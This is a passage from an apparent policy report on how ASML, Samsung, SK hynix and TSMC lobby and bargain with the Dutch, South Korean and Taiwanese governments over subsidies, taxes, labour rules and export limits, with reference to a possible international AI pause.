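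Transport improvements came more slowly. In January 2026, nearly two years after the announcement, the state released the first €52 million for a €200 million set of cycle paths, bus routes and similar works. Metropoolregio Eindhoven's *Terugkoppeling uitkomsten BO MIRT 2025* (2026), a report by the association of the region's 21 municipalities, records that ministers left two of the three steps in enlarging Eindhoven's railway to the next cabinet. On 16 October 2026, the cabinet set out €740 million of transport investment, €635 million of it from the state. Provincie Noord-Brabant's *Aangekondigd investeringspakket Rijk maakt verdere investeringen in infrastructuur Brainportregio mogelijk* (2026) makes clear that this carries out the existing agreements and adds no new money.

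Housing is furthest behind. Gemeente Son en Breugel's *Beethoven Wonen gives housing projects an extra boost by awarding subsidies* reports the first grants under one of the schemes, which total €12.7 million for 21 projects with more than 1,300 homes. In May 2026 national officials had to remind the municipalities that plenty of subsidy was still available, according to Metropoolregio Eindhoven's *Terugkoppeling BO Brainport 27 mei 2026* (2026).

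Money cannot solve the grid problem quickly. Omroep Brabant's *Grootste partij trekt aan de bel over groei ASML* (2026) reports that about 55,000 planned homes in the province cannot get a connection for now, nearly half of them in the Eindhoven region, and that three-quarters of the region's building plans could stall for years without a quick solution. Under rules that took effect on 1 July, grid operators may no longer reserve capacity for small users such as new homes, and the broadcaster reports that ASML now has priority over them. Provincie Noord-Brabant's *Brabant breidt crisisaanpak netcongestie uit en start pilots voor netbewuste woningbouw* (2026) describes how Knoop XL, beside Eindhoven station and one of the two large housing sites in the Beethoven agreement, has become a test site for building with very little grid capacity.

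Zeedijk, an MP for the centrist party New Social Contract, had anticipated this problem in another written exchange (Zeedijk and Adriaansens, 2024), asking the minister to guarantee that homes and public services would come before business growth in the queue for electricity. The minister gave no guarantee. She replied that the regulator decided on priority, and that its framework favoured hospitals, schools and the police, with no special category for business. Two years later ASML was nevertheless ahead of the homes. The grid rules are general, so this was not necessarily a favour to ASML. But together with the nitrogen permit, its place in the queue means the company can build while shortages hold up much of the housing its growth will require.

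### Taxes, migrants and students

The tax break for expatriates lets an employer pay part of a foreign recruit's salary tax-free for up to five years. The tax-free share had been 30%, but for people who arrived from 2024, parliament cut it in steps: 30% for the first 20 months, 20% for the next 20 and 10% for the last 20. Later in 2024 a new coalition, in which Wilders's party was the largest, replaced the steps with 30% until the end of 2026 and a flat 27% from 2027. The steps would have averaged 20% over five years, so the 27% rate gave ASML and other employers back seven of the ten percentage points they had lost.

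Their campaign against the tax on share buybacks also succeeded. The minister told parliament in February 2025 that the cabinet had largely reversed both measures to keep policy predictable. At a parliamentary hearing that May, ASML still complained that the expatriate scheme had gone through four versions in three years, according to Bloomberg's *ASML Urges Consistency on Taxes After Dutch Government U-Turn* (2025).

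These reversals are better evidence of business influence than the roads and houses. A coalition dominated by an anti-immigration party restored most of a tax privilege for well-paid foreigners, though few of its voters are likely to have asked for this. But ASML did not achieve this alone, since many large companies wanted the same thing. The government was also already partly willing, since the cuts had come from amendments in parliament and the caretaker cabinet had promised in December 2023 to look for other ways to raise the money.

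On students, the cabinet was preparing a law to limit teaching in foreign languages, but its letter of March 2024 suggested that technical degrees could stay in English where a region's economy depended on them and graduates were scarce. In 2025 the education minister went further and dropped a planned test to decide which existing courses could continue in another language. Universities had fought that test for their own reasons. Wilders pulled out of the government in June 2025 over asylum, and Jetten, whose liberal party D66 is much friendlier to international universities, became prime minister in February 2026. ASML's warnings may have helped protect technical courses, but the election probably did more to change the general direction of policy.

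### How ASML lobbies

ASML spends little on outside lobbying for a company of its size. Its *Global Advocacy Report* for 2025 puts membership fees and similar contributions at €1.77 million, up from €1.04 million in 2023. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, ASML takes in that much revenue in about twenty minutes. More than €1.07 million of the 2025 total went to VNO-NCW, the main Dutch employers' federation, up from €250,000 in 2023. The rest went to technology and chip industry associations in the Netherlands, Germany, Brussels, the United States and South Korea, and to the European Round Table for Industry, a club of chief executives. In 2023 ASML also paid an American firm €155,000 for help with the press and think tanks in Washington.

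The report describes ASML's lobbying topics only broadly. The company wants to keep its technological lead, widen its access to markets and preserve its "license to operate", and it seeks government grants for research. It makes no political donations and appears in the lobbying registers of the European Union, the United States and Germany. The report does not list the bills ASML lobbies on or give the number of staff who lobby, and its total for lobbying spending leaves out their salaries.

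ASML pays no fee for its most valuable access to government. In its letter of March 2024, the cabinet promised the company talks on export controls every two weeks with officials, every month with senior officials and every quarter at political level. In January 2025 the economic affairs minister also set up the Semicon Board NL, an advisory body where ASML and other chip companies sit with the ministers for economic affairs, education, foreign trade and defence. The Dutch government has said that the sector's full support there strengthens its position in Europe. Culpepper's quiet politics would take place in forums like these, and a government drafting the technical rules of an AI pause could consult ASML there without creating a new forum.

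In 2025, after Wennink had left ASML, the government asked him to advise on Dutch competitiveness. His report that December, *De route naar toekomstige welvaart* ("The route to future prosperity"), called for more than €150 billion of extra investment by 2035. Jetten's cabinet has since set up a ministerial task force on future prosperity and earning capacity. Less than two years after warning in 2024 that ASML might grow elsewhere, Wennink was helping the state decide what to offer business in general.

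### What Dutch critics say

Some critics thought the package addressed the wrong complaint. An opinion column in Wynia's Week, *Het vestigingsklimaat is bijzaak. Het politieke klimaat zit ASML dwars*, argued that ASML's real grievance was with politics, above all the government's readiness to follow American restrictions on sales to China. It also argued that more help for entrepreneurs who might found the next ASML would have been better. When the package came out, Computable doubted that it would satisfy companies whose main complaints were about tax.

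Others asked why the public should pay. Zeedijk argued that such a profitable sector ought to contribute significantly, partly because the deal would set a precedent for later ones. The minister agreed that the sector's interest in the projects was evident but named no sum. Her answers also showed that the education ministry will cover half of the yearly training money from 2031. Part of that will come from cuts to the general funding of vocational schools, universities and the national research council, so students and scientists with no connection to chips will bear some of the cost.

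In Eindhoven the argument is about fairness between ASML and its neighbours. PRO, a left-wing party and the largest on the council, voted for the campus in March 2026. By October it was asking whether the city could stay in balance if 20,000 people came to work there while homes and public services waited for electricity. Its group leader told Omroep Brabant that councillors had not had this information when they voted. The region also wants €613 million for schools, sport, culture and care. Its municipalities are willing to pay half, but the cabinet had not agreed to pay the rest by 18 November, according to Omroep Brabant's *Brainport wil 613 miljoen euro voor scholen, sport, cultuur en zorg* (2026).

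### Was the threat credible?

ASML was never likely to leave Veldhoven. The government estimates that each ASML job supports another 2.5 in the company's supply chain, much of which is made up of small and medium-sized firms nearby. A planning notice in Eindhoven's Gemeenteblad (2026) describes ASML's strong preference for expanding close to its headquarters. The city had reason to stress this preference because it had to justify the new zoning, but ASML's own conduct is consistent with it. The company signed up for a site a few kilometres away before the state had built anything, and said it chose the location to keep key activities closely connected.

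The narrower threat, that some of the growth would go abroad, was more believable because ASML already had factories in the United States. The threat was also partly a forecast, since a company that cannot get a grid connection or house its new staff has to build elsewhere, even if it would prefer to stay. Ministers could not tell how much of Wennink's warning was bargaining and how much simply described the shortages, and they had little reason to wait and find out. The headquarters was a separate worry because a legal seat is far easier to move than a factory, as Shell and Unilever had shown. That may be why the cabinet's letter mentioned ASML's headquarters as well as its expansion.

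Neither threat would help ASML much against an international limit on chipmaking machines, which would apply wherever it assembled them.

### Would the state have paid anyway?

Some of the money was coming regardless of ASML's threat. In November 2022 the state and the region had already agreed to spend €1.6 billion on transport and housing for Brainport, including early versions of the station interchange and the bus line to Veldhoven. On 21 November 2023, the day before the election and two months before Wennink's January interview, the economic affairs ministry told parliament that this was not enough and that the region also needed more technical talent and more certainty about electricity (Dutch government, 2023). The €352 million for technology lessons had gone through the ordinary process of the National Growth Fund, a state investment fund. Without it, the state's share of the package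 falls to about €1.38 billion.

The threat seems to have mattered most for the size and speed of the remainder. Beethoven included €450 million for training, which the 2022 agreement had not funded. Nearly €1.3 billion came from the Growth Fund, which the government had frozen that same month, so the cabinet made an exception for this project while others could not get money. A caretaker cabinet would not normally make such a commitment during coalition talks. The government has since traced the package to concerns that the industry, "led by ASML", raised in early 2024. The dates support this account, although politicians like to present spending as a response to an emergency.

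Parliament's support for the package makes it harder to treat it as a concession forced out of the state. The cabinet said it was carrying out motions sponsored by the Christian Democrats, New Social Contract and a small Calvinist party. The next coalition kept the plan, and in July 2024 the Dutch government told parliament that Beethoven was as urgent as before. Most parties already wanted ASML to grow in the Netherlands before the company asked for anything, and they disagreed with it mainly over migrants and taxes.

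The Dutch government held firm on security. It extended its export controls on chipmaking equipment in September 2024 and again in April 2025, after promising ASML regular talks on the subject.

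## Samsung, SK Hynix and South Korea: what the conglomerates get and what they are refused

Samsung and SK hynix are far larger relative to their home economy than ASML is, but their size does not guarantee them the policies they want. For two years the National Assembly has resisted one of the industry's main requests, an exemption for chip researchers from South Korea's 52-hour limit on the working week. A conservative government backed the exemption, and so does the industry ministry of the liberal government that followed, but by late November 2026 it was still not law. The industry obtained tax relief, infrastructure and land much more easily over the same period.

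### How the chaebol reach the government

The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry (KCCI) represents all Korean business. Its chairman, Chey Tae-won, also heads SK Group, which controls SK hynix, so the group is often among those that would gain most from the looser rules the chamber asks for. The Korea Semiconductor Industry Association has a narrower membership, and senior executives of Samsung and SK hynix take turns chairing it. In February 2025 it publicly urged the Assembly to relax the 52-hour limit on the working week for chipmakers, as The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Association* reported.

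Former Samsung executives have also become legislators. Koh Dong-jin ran the company's mobile phone business before he won a seat in 2024 for the conservative People Power Party. Yang Hyang-ja, a former executive in Samsung's memory business, led the group that drafted the first large chip tax bill in 2022. The bill proposed a 20% tax credit for big companies' investment, a rate they got in 2025.

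Company leaders also meet presidents and ministers directly. In the summer of 2026 President Lee Jae Myung held two public-private meetings on a new round of chip investment, the second on 10 August. The next day, at SK hynix's building site in Yongin, south of Seoul, the company's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told a Democratic Party committee that no single company could manage expansion on this scale. *The Special Act on Semiconductors Took Effect Today* (Song, 2026) reports that he asked for full support with water, power and skilled staff.

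When the industry and labour ministers met chip companies in March 2025 to discuss longer hours, no employee representative took part, according to The Korea Times' *Chip industry unsatisfied with 6-month exemption from 52-hour workweek law*. Companies nonetheless needed their employees' consent for any extension.

### The pardon of Lee Jae-yong

Private access has also led to crime. In 2017 a Seoul court convicted Lee Jae-yong, Samsung's heir and effective leader, of bribing President Park Geun-hye through payments that benefited her confidante, Choi Soon-sil. Lee was consolidating his control of the group at the time, helped by a 2015 merger of two Samsung companies. The state pension fund, a large shareholder, had voted for the merger. In January 2021, after appeals and a retrial, a court sentenced Lee to two and a half years in prison for bribes of about 8.6 billion won.

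He served little more than half of that sentence. The liberal government of Moon Jae-in released him on parole in August 2021. A year later Moon's conservative successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, pardoned him, although Yoon had helped investigate the case as a prosecutor. The pardon lifted a five-year ban on Lee working for the company. Yoon's government said the country needed Lee and several other business leaders to help it through an economic crisis by investing in technology and creating jobs. Business associations had petitioned for the pardon, and polls showed that most voters supported it. An earlier government had also cited the economy when it pardoned Chey in 2015, after his conviction for embezzlement.

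Officials rarely make Lindblom's argument as openly as they did with this pardon, when they set aside a criminal penalty because they hoped the offender would invest. But the pardon cost the budget nothing, and no organised group lost income or rights, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a concession hurts such a group.

Lee still faced charges of stock manipulation and accounting fraud over the 2015 merger. A court acquitted him in February 2024, an appeals court agreed a year later, and the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittal in July 2025. These verdicts are not good evidence of political favour, since state prosecutors appealed the first two.

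### The request for longer hours

South Korea began phasing in the 52-hour week in 2018, under Moon, to reduce some of the longest working hours in the rich world. The limit allows 40 ordinary hours and 12 of overtime.

Koh made the industry's case against it in a statement that The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Alum Godongjin* reported. He argued that engineers have to work long hours while a chip is in development, often on several custom versions for different customers at once. He said competitors in the United States, Taiwan and Japan can allow this, but Korean companies have to send people home. The largest union at Samsung Electronics replied that a company cannot become more competitive by sacrificing its workers.

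Koh introduced a special bill for the chip industry in June 2024, and in November his party proposed a version with the exemption. The Democratic Party held a majority in the Assembly, and most of its members on the subcommittee handling the bill opposed the exemption. The two sides also disagreed over whether the law should use the word "subsidy". In February 2025 Lee Jae Myung, then the Democratic leader, briefly seemed open to an exception for well-paid researchers, but the unions objected and his party continued to oppose it.

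The same legislators did, however, raise the tax credit for chip companies' investment on 27 February, by 239 votes to 14, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'5%p Increase in Tax Credit for Semiconductor Companies' K-Chips Act Passed* (2025).

Yoon's government could not change the law without the Assembly, so it changed the guidelines for applying it. Employers could already ask the labour minister to approve extra hours for up to three months at a time. On 12 March 2025 the acting president, Choi Sang-mok, announced that approval for chip researchers could last six months, with a possible extension of another six. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Extension of Special Overtime Work for Semiconductor R&D Expanded*, researchers could work up to 64 hours a week for the first three months and 60 for the next three, with compulsory health checks.

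Business associations welcomed the change in public but kept asking for a law, since the industry had wanted an exemption of up to three years. The Korea Times reported that even the presidential office called it an emergency measure. Unions called it an attempt to gut the 52-hour week.

Yoon had lost his powers in December 2024 after declaring martial law, and Lee Jae Myung won the election that followed in June 2025. Lee's party now controlled both the presidency and the Assembly, and moved the chip bill forward without the 52-hour workweek exemption. When an Assembly committee approved the bill on 4 December 2025, both main parties attached an opinion that recognised the need for exceptions for researchers and promised further talks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Special Act Passes Judiciary Committee Without 52-Hour Workweek Exemption* (2025). The Semiconductor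 Special Act passed on 29 January 2026 and provided for a presidential committee, faster permits and public money for infrastructure, but did not change working hours.

### How little the companies used the extra hours

The March 2025 guidelines made it possible to see how often chip companies would use something close to what they had asked for. In about 18 months, the companies filed 62 applications for extra research hours, only four of which asked for six months. Samsung filed 22, including two for six months, and SK hynix filed five, all for shorter periods. Lee Yong-woo, a Democratic legislator who opposes the exemption, obtained the figures from the labour ministry, and The Asia Business Daily published them in *Calls for Semiconductor Rule Relaxation, but Only 4 Applications Filed* (2026).

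The count of six-month applications is weaker evidence than it looks. A six-month approval cut the weekly limit from 64 hours to 60 halfway through, while a company that took three months and then passed a review could keep its researchers at 64, so companies that expected to pass had a reason to choose the shorter period. Companies had also complained about the burden of applying and might have filed more applications with less paperwork. One application can cover many people, so 62 applications does not necessarily mean that few engineers worked longer.

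In 2025, the researchers approved to work more than 52 hours a week averaged 49.9 hours at Samsung and 46.3 at SK hynix, and they mostly stayed below the 52-hour limit. These averages can conceal short periods of long hours. An engineer who works 60 hours a week for a month before a customer's test and 45 hours a week for the next two months averages 50, yet the limit would have restricted them in the weeks that mattered most. But this is an argument for occasional flexibility, which the existing system already provides.

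The limit also does not explain why Samsung fell behind in HBM. From 2023 to April 2025, Samsung received 25 approvals for extra chip research hours, while SK hynix received none even as it was becoming Nvidia's dominant supplier.

The companies may want the exemption for reasons other than the number of hours. Exempt employees could work longer without ministry approval, and unions fear they would do so without overtime pay. Employers in other industries would also like looser rules, and an exemption for chips is the most persuasive first step. The KCCI and the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represent far more than chipmakers, have pushed for it as hard as anyone. The usage figures suggest that a refusal does Samsung and SK hynix little harm, so the dispute may be better evidence of the bargaining power of Korean employers in general than of what the two companies would do to protect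 their chip sales.

### The exemption comes back

On 29 June 2026 President Lee's government unveiled "megaprojects" to build chip factories, AI data centres and robotics outside the Seoul region. The largest is a chip cluster in Honam, the south-western region around the city of Gwangju, with planned investment of about 800 trillion won. The industry ministry began drafting a law for special zones to support the projects. The Korea Times' *Labor deregulation push for megaproject zones sparks backlash* reports that the ministry based its labour proposals, including the 52-hour exemption, on suggestions from business groups. The draft would also let employers keep workers on fixed-term contracts for four years instead of two and use more agency staff.

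Hacker and Pierson expected business to have the most influence at this early stage. The Democratic Party had kept the exemption out of one law, but only months later a Democratic government was considering it for another.

The idea then ran into opposition within the government. At the meeting on 10 August the president put off a decision (Herald Business, US edition, 2026, *Mega zone law this year, decision on 52-hour exception deferred*, in Korean). The labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, once led the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, one of the country's two large union federations. In September he proposed talks between unions, employers and ministries, and his ministry said the government had not yet taken a position (Ko Hong-ju, 2026, *Labour minister proposes social dialogue on mega zone law*, in Korean). A month later the industry minister told legislators his ministry wanted the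 law to include the labour exceptions.

The Democratic Party dealt with the split by introducing two bills, one on 20 October with the exemption and one on 21 October without it. The first would let researchers in the top 3% of earners agree in writing with their employer to work outside the legal limits on hours, rest breaks and days off (Jung, 2026, *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions*). The party's floor leader set no deadline for a final version. NewsTomato's *Two bills on the 52-hour week after labour backlash* (2026, in Korean) reported that political observers expected the party to adopt the exemption eventually and saw the second bill as a gesture to the unions.

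The top-3% rule is narrower than the industry's earlier request, which covered chip researchers regardless of pay. The difference may be small at SK hynix, which shares a tenth of its operating profit with its staff under a 2025 wage deal. After a year of record profits, many of its engineers could well earn enough to qualify.

On the day of the first bill, six business associations, including the KCCI, called the plan for a version without labour exceptions "very regrettable". They promised fair pay and health protection for exempt staff, and said they would try to invest and hire more in the regions (Park Ji-eun, 2026, *Six business groups regret zone bill without labour exceptions*, in Korean). Business groups also make an exit threat, though a much vaguer one than ASML's, by arguing that companies are increasingly considering places abroad with more favourable rules.

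Seven political parties and 83 civic groups have demanded the bill's withdrawal, calling it a favour to the chaebol in the name of regional development (Park Sang-hyuk, 2026, *Favours for companies, no safeguards for residents*, in Korean). Unions, employers and officials agreed on an agenda for their talks on 2 November, with working hours second and fixed-term contracts third (Choi Yong-rak, 2026, *Talks on labour exceptions in the zone law begin in earnest*, in Korean).

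The government had wanted the law passed in the Assembly's regular session, which ends on 9 December. But *Why labor disputes are stalling Korea's regional industrial ambitions* (Lim, 2026) reports that four competing bills were still stuck there on 23 November, mainly because of the dispute over labour rules. So the law, which would give the two companies money, permits and land, has stalled partly because employers also want the labour exceptions.

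### What the companies were given

The table lists the main concessions. The 2023 figures come from The Asia Business Daily, the figures on the holding-company plan from The Korea Times' *Will new shareholding rule encourage conglomerates' investments?* (2025), and the figures on the zones from Kim Hyun-dong's Korean-language *320 regulatory exemptions for mega-regional zones* (2026).

| Date | Measure | Amount | Stage |
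|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Investment tax credit for large companies in chips and other strategic technologies | from 8% to 15% | Law |
| February 2025 | The same credit, for chips | from 15% to 20% | Law |
| December 2025 | National Growth Fund for strategic industries | 150 trillion won over five years | Operating |
| December 2025 | Stake that a company in SK hynix's position must hold in its own subsidiaries | from 100% to 50% | Government plan |
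| August 2026 | Public share of the cost of power, water and roads for chip clusters | 50–100% | Law |
| October 2026 | Exemptions from other regulations in special zones | about 320 | Bill |

The tax credit is the simplest of these. It lets a company subtract a fifth of the cost of a new factory from its tax bill. The Asia Business Daily's *'K Chips Act' Passes National Assembly Tax Subcommittee* estimated that the 2025 increase alone would save Samsung about 2 trillion won a year and SK hynix about 500 billion. Samsung has since raised its investment, so its saving is probably larger. Even so, 2 trillion won is less than 2% of Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026.

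Infrastructure matters more, because money alone does not connect a factory to the grid. Before the Semiconductor Special Act took effect on 11 August 2026, the government had brought forward the target completion dates for the two large industrial complexes in Yongin, from 2045 to 2033 for SK hynix's and from 2047 to 2039 for Samsung's. Song says the government can meet these targets only if the support under the act arrives as planned. A special account will fund the policy until 2036. In Honam, the government plans to move a military airport out of Gwangju by 2028 so that the chip complex can use the site.

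The zone bill would also allow exemptions from building density rules, shorten environmental assessments and reserve housing for employees. Companies and local governments could choose exemptions from a list and request others that are not on it. A separate fast track would cut the time needed to prepare a chip site from more than ten years to under five. Kim Hyun-dong reports that officials had not counted how many of the 320 exemptions were new, and the figure partly serves to advertise the law.

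The holding-company plan is the concession most clearly made for one company, SK hynix. South Korean law limits how many layers of companies a chaebol can have, because each layer lets a family control more assets with less of its own money. SK's holding company owns 31.5% of the investment firm SK Square, which owns 20.07% of SK hynix. At that depth, SK hynix must own all of any subsidiary it has. The plan would let outside investors own up to half of a subsidiary. A subsidiary set up for the purpose could then raise money, build a chip factory and lease it to SK hynix.

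SK hynix could have raised the money by issuing new shares, but that would have diluted SK Square's stake, which is barely above the 20% the law requires. The lease arrangement pays for factories and also protects the family's control. Solidarity for Economic Reform, a civic group, said that SK had demanded the change and that the public could bear the risk if the National Growth Fund invested. It argued that SK hynix should use its profits first, then borrow, then issue shares. The company said at the time that it needed about 600 trillion won over several years. Its record profits since then strengthen the group's argument.

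The state refuses the conglomerates some support. The Assembly excluded large companies when it extended a separate temporary tax credit in February 2025, as The Asia Business Daily's *Business and Industry Welcome the Passage of the K-Chips Act* reported. South Korea also relies mainly on tax relief, while the United States and Japan give companies cash. In December 2022 the finance ministry persuaded the Assembly to set the main credit for large companies at only 8%, but Yoon ordered a rethink within days, and three months later the rate was 15%.

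### Why money comes more easily than hours

Party control may help explain why the exemption stalled, but not why the tax credit fared so much better. The Democratic Party has close ties to the unions, and a conservative majority might have passed the exemption long ago. Yet in February 2025 the same Democratic-majority Assembly passed the tax credit almost unanimously and left the exemption stuck in a subcommittee. Both main parties have since kept competing to help chipmakers. In November 2026 legislators from each sponsored a further tax credit, this time for companies that make and sell chips and other strategic products in the country (The Korea Herald's *Tax credits for strategic product manufacturers, legal framework for mega-regional industrial zones* (2026)).

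The unions are a better explanation. Hardly anyone organises against a tax credit, because it costs each taxpayer only a little, but longer hours would fall on particular workers, who have large unions to defend them. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions alone has more than a million members. The civic groups that objected to the holding-company plan had good arguments but no comparable membership, and the government planned to go ahead anyway.

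Labour law has moved against employers under President Lee. In August 2025 the Assembly passed the "yellow envelope" law, which makes it easier for subcontracted workers to bargain with the large company that uses their labour. A safety law announced in October 2026 allows surcharges of up to 5% of a company's average operating profit if its failings lead to three or more deaths in a year. The chaebol also lost outside labour law in July 2025, when the Assembly extended company directors' legal duties to cover shareholders as well as the company, despite strong objections from business. Unions were not the main force behind that change. Many of South Korea's roughly 14 million small investors believed that controlling families had enriched themselves at their expense. The companies therefore seem to lose when many voters expect to be worse off if the companies get what they want.

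South Korea's chipmakers got money from parliament in bad times and good, so the boom in memory chips explains only part of their success. Parliament raised the tax credit in 2023, when memory makers were losing money, and again in early 2025, when Samsung was struggling in HBM. It passed the Special Act in 2026, when profits were at a record. Over that time the argument for support changed from rescue to expansion. If anything, the boom should have weakened the companies' case for an exemption from the 52-hour limit, since they were earning more than ever under it, yet the exemption came back at the height of the boom.

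It more likely returned because the government now wants something specific from the companies. Honam is the Democratic Party's electoral stronghold, and it has lost people and jobs to the capital for decades. Samsung and SK hynix plan to spend about 895 trillion won there, including on AI infrastructure, but have not made their final investment decisions. Kim Yong-seok, a chip specialist at Gachon University whom Song quotes, thinks Yongin should come first. The companies can ask for more in return for helping the president with his regional policy than for building where they would have built anyway.

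This also makes the money ambiguous evidence of the companies' power. The Democratic legislator who sponsored the Special Act represents Gwangju, where the new cluster is planned. He and his colleagues have their own reasons to vote for power lines and roads, as Dutch ministers had in Eindhoven. The exemption is a better test, because many of the governing party's supporters oppose it. If the Assembly eventually passes it, even in the narrower form, that would be stronger evidence for the company-led view than any of the tax credits.

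The refusal is weaker evidence of what would happen in an AI pause, because a limit on chip sales would hurt many of the people who have opposed the companies on other questions. SK hynix's workers share directly in its profits, and millions of small investors hold chip stocks. Unions and shareholders might therefore side with the two companies. If so, a government in Seoul that wanted to join such a limit would have few large groups of voters to support it against the companies, and good reason to offer the companies money.

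## TSMC and Taiwan: who follows whom

TSMC is the only one of the four companies with a cabinet minister on its board. Taiwan's government is also one of its largest shareholders and can legally block the company from building a plant abroad. Officials have said for years that TSMC's best technology must stay on the island. Over the same period, the company's planned investment in Arizona has grown from the $12 billion announced in 2020 to $265 billion. If the government leads TSMC, its powers should have had some effect on those plans.

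### One seat in ten

When Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987, a government development fund put up about 48% of the capital and the Dutch electronics company Philips put up a little over a quarter. Officials pressed reluctant Taiwanese businesses to provide most of the rest.

The state has since sold most of its holding, and press reports differ on how much is left. According to TSMC's annual report for 2025, the cabinet's National Development Fund held about 1.65 billion shares on 17 December 2025, or 6.38% of the company, and a government-managed labour pension fund held another 1.20%. The cabinet therefore gains directly when TSMC prospers. TSMC declared dividends of about NT$22 a share on its 2025 profits, or roughly NT$36 billion for the development fund alone.

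The government has much less control over what TSMC does. Seven of the board's ten directors are independent, and the development fund has one seat, held since September 2025 by Yeh Chun-hsien, the minister in charge of economic planning. TSMC lists five of the ten directors as American. An article in *Foreign Policy* in November 2025 argued that this arrangement gives the government little real say. The fund's voting power supports that view, since its one director cannot block a factory and its 6.38% stake cannot outvote the foreign funds that own far more.

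The seat does give the government information, since a minister is present when the board votes on capital spending. People also move between the government and TSMC. Kung Ming-hsin, the economics minister, whose ministry approves TSMC's investments abroad, used to hold the development fund's seat. Lin Chuan, one of the independent directors, is a former premier. These ties may help the government guide TSMC, but they may equally lead ministers to adopt the company's views.

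### The power to refuse

The government's stronger power comes from Article 22 of the Industrial Innovation Act, which the legislature rewrote in April 2025. Under the official text, a company needs approval before it invests abroad if the country, the industry or the technology is on a government list, or if the sum is large enough. The economics ministry can refuse all or part of the plan, or attach conditions, on any of four grounds:

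- The investment affects national security.
- It would harm Taiwan's economic development.
- It would affect the government's compliance with a treaty or agreement.
- The company has broken labour law and left a major dispute unresolved.

After the company has invested, the ministry can also order changes or, in serious cases, tell it to withdraw the investment.

Lee (2025), in *Corporate Double Exposure*, traces the approach to 2002 guidelines on chip investment in China, which sent sensitive projects to a task force that could include the security agencies. She argues that the new law exposes companies to official discretion at home as well as conflicting rules abroad, and that the state may increasingly treat chipmakers as instruments of national strategy.

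The ministry can repeatedly fine TSMC up to NT$10 million, but this would have little effect because the company takes in that much revenue within minutes. An order to stop or withdraw would hurt TSMC far more. In Arizona, however, such an order would cause a dispute with Washington as well as with the company, so a minister would think hard before giving it.

The N-1 and N-2 rules are policies that ministers announce and officials apply when they review a plan. Article 22 contains no rule about generations of chip technology, so the cabinet can tighten or loosen these policies without going back to the legislature.

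### How the N-2 rule works

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing technology a node and name it after a size in nanometres, although that size no longer matches any part of the chip. TSMC's recent nodes are N5, N3 and N2. N4 is an improved version of N5 and belongs to the same generation. The next nodes are A16 and A14, whose names are in tenths of a nanometre.

In Taiwan, TSMC has made N2 chips in volume since late 2025. Its first Arizona plant has made N4 chips since late 2024, and the second is due to start making N3 chips in 2027. N3 is one generation behind N2, and N4 is two. The N-2 rule therefore permits N4 production in Arizona but would not yet permit N3. The looser N-1 rule would permit both.

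When TSMC may use N3 abroad depends on whether officials count A16 as a new generation. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* points out that A16 is essentially a late version of N2 with the power wiring moved to the back of the chip. If officials call it a new generation, N3 becomes legal abroad as soon as A16 enters production in Taiwan. If they call it a version of N2, TSMC can't use N3 abroad until production starts on A14, which TSMC describes as a full-node improvement.

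| Most advanced node in production in Taiwan | N-2 permits abroad if A16 is a new generation | N-2 permits abroad if A16 is a version of N2 |
|---|---|---|
| N2 | N4 | N4 |
| A16 | N3 | N4 |
| A14 | N2 | N3 |

Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy minister for science and technology, said that if TSMC developed a 1.2- or 1.4-nanometre process in Taiwan, it could use only its 1.6-nanometre process abroad. His example leaves unclear whether the overseas process must be one step or two behind the domestic one, because 1.6 is two steps back from 1.2 but only one from 1.4.

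It is also unclear whether the N-2 rule applies as of the date a plant is approved or the date it opens. In March 2026 the economics ministry allowed TSMC to use N3 at its second plant in Japan, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (2026). N3 was then only one generation behind the most advanced process in Taiwan. But the plant will not open until 2028, when TSMC plans to be making A14 chips in Taiwan. The approval fits the rule only if officials applied it as of the opening date.

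Neither rule is publicly known to have stopped a TSMC plan. The ministry may never have needed to refuse one, because TSMC has reasons to start each node in Taiwan even without the rules. The engineers who develop a process work there and need to be close to the first factory that uses it. By the time a node is reliable enough to move overseas, the next one is usually well advanced in Taiwan. TSMC can also time its applications to comply with the rules.

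The third Arizona plant, which TSMC intends for N2 and A16, could be a harder test. Under the N-2 rule, TSMC could not make A16 in Arizona until it was producing the successor to A14 in Taiwan, and American customers may not want to wait that long.

### From Arizona to Texas

The government's position on 2-nanometre chips has shifted more than once. In late 2024, then economics minister Kuo Jyh-huei dismissed the idea of changing the rules. Within two months, DatacenterDynamics noted, he was saying that private businesses should make their own decisions. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Kuo's ministry announced on 10 January 2025, ten days before Donald Trump returned to office, that it would no longer restrict TSMC from investing in 2-nanometre production in the United States. The Taipei Times described the abandoned rule as a lag of two generations, while DatacenterDynamics described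 it as a lag of one.

Taiwan's government may have given up very little, though it appears to have given way. TSMC did not expect to make 2-nanometre chips in Arizona until about 2028. A one-generation rule would have allowed this once A16 was in production in Taiwan, which DatacenterDynamics expected in the second half of 2026.

On 3 March 2025 Trump and TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, announced at the White House that the company would invest another $100 billion in the United States, for a total of $165 billion. TweakTown's *President Trump announces TSMC will be investing another $100 billion* quotes Wei crediting Trump's "vision and support" for the company's move into American production. It is not publicly clear how much Taiwan's government knew beforehand, but its economics ministry had not yet approved the new spending. President Lai Ching-te appeared with Wei in Taipei three days later,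 and both denied that Washington had applied pressure. Opposition politicians accused the government of handing over TSMC as protection money.

The government then became stricter. The legislature passed the new Article 22 in April, and Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed that an N-1 rule would apply to TSMC's American plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*. By the end of the year officials were talking about N-2. Both rules concerned the age of the technology, which mattered to Taiwanese voters worried about losing the industry. Neither required TSMC to cut its announced investment, and the company could still decide how many plants to build.

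In January 2026 Taiwan and the United States reached a trade agreement in which TSMC's factories were the main thing Taipei had to offer. Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States in exchange for exemptions from possible tariffs on chips. Tom's Hardware noted that this sum largely reflected plans already announced, with TSMC as the biggest spender. Some reports gave a figure of $500 billion because they added the $250 billion in credit guarantees that the Taiwanese government also promised. Zuhair reported in *TSMC and Taiwan to Pour $500 Billion Into U.S. Chipmaking* that the N-2 rule survived the negotiations.

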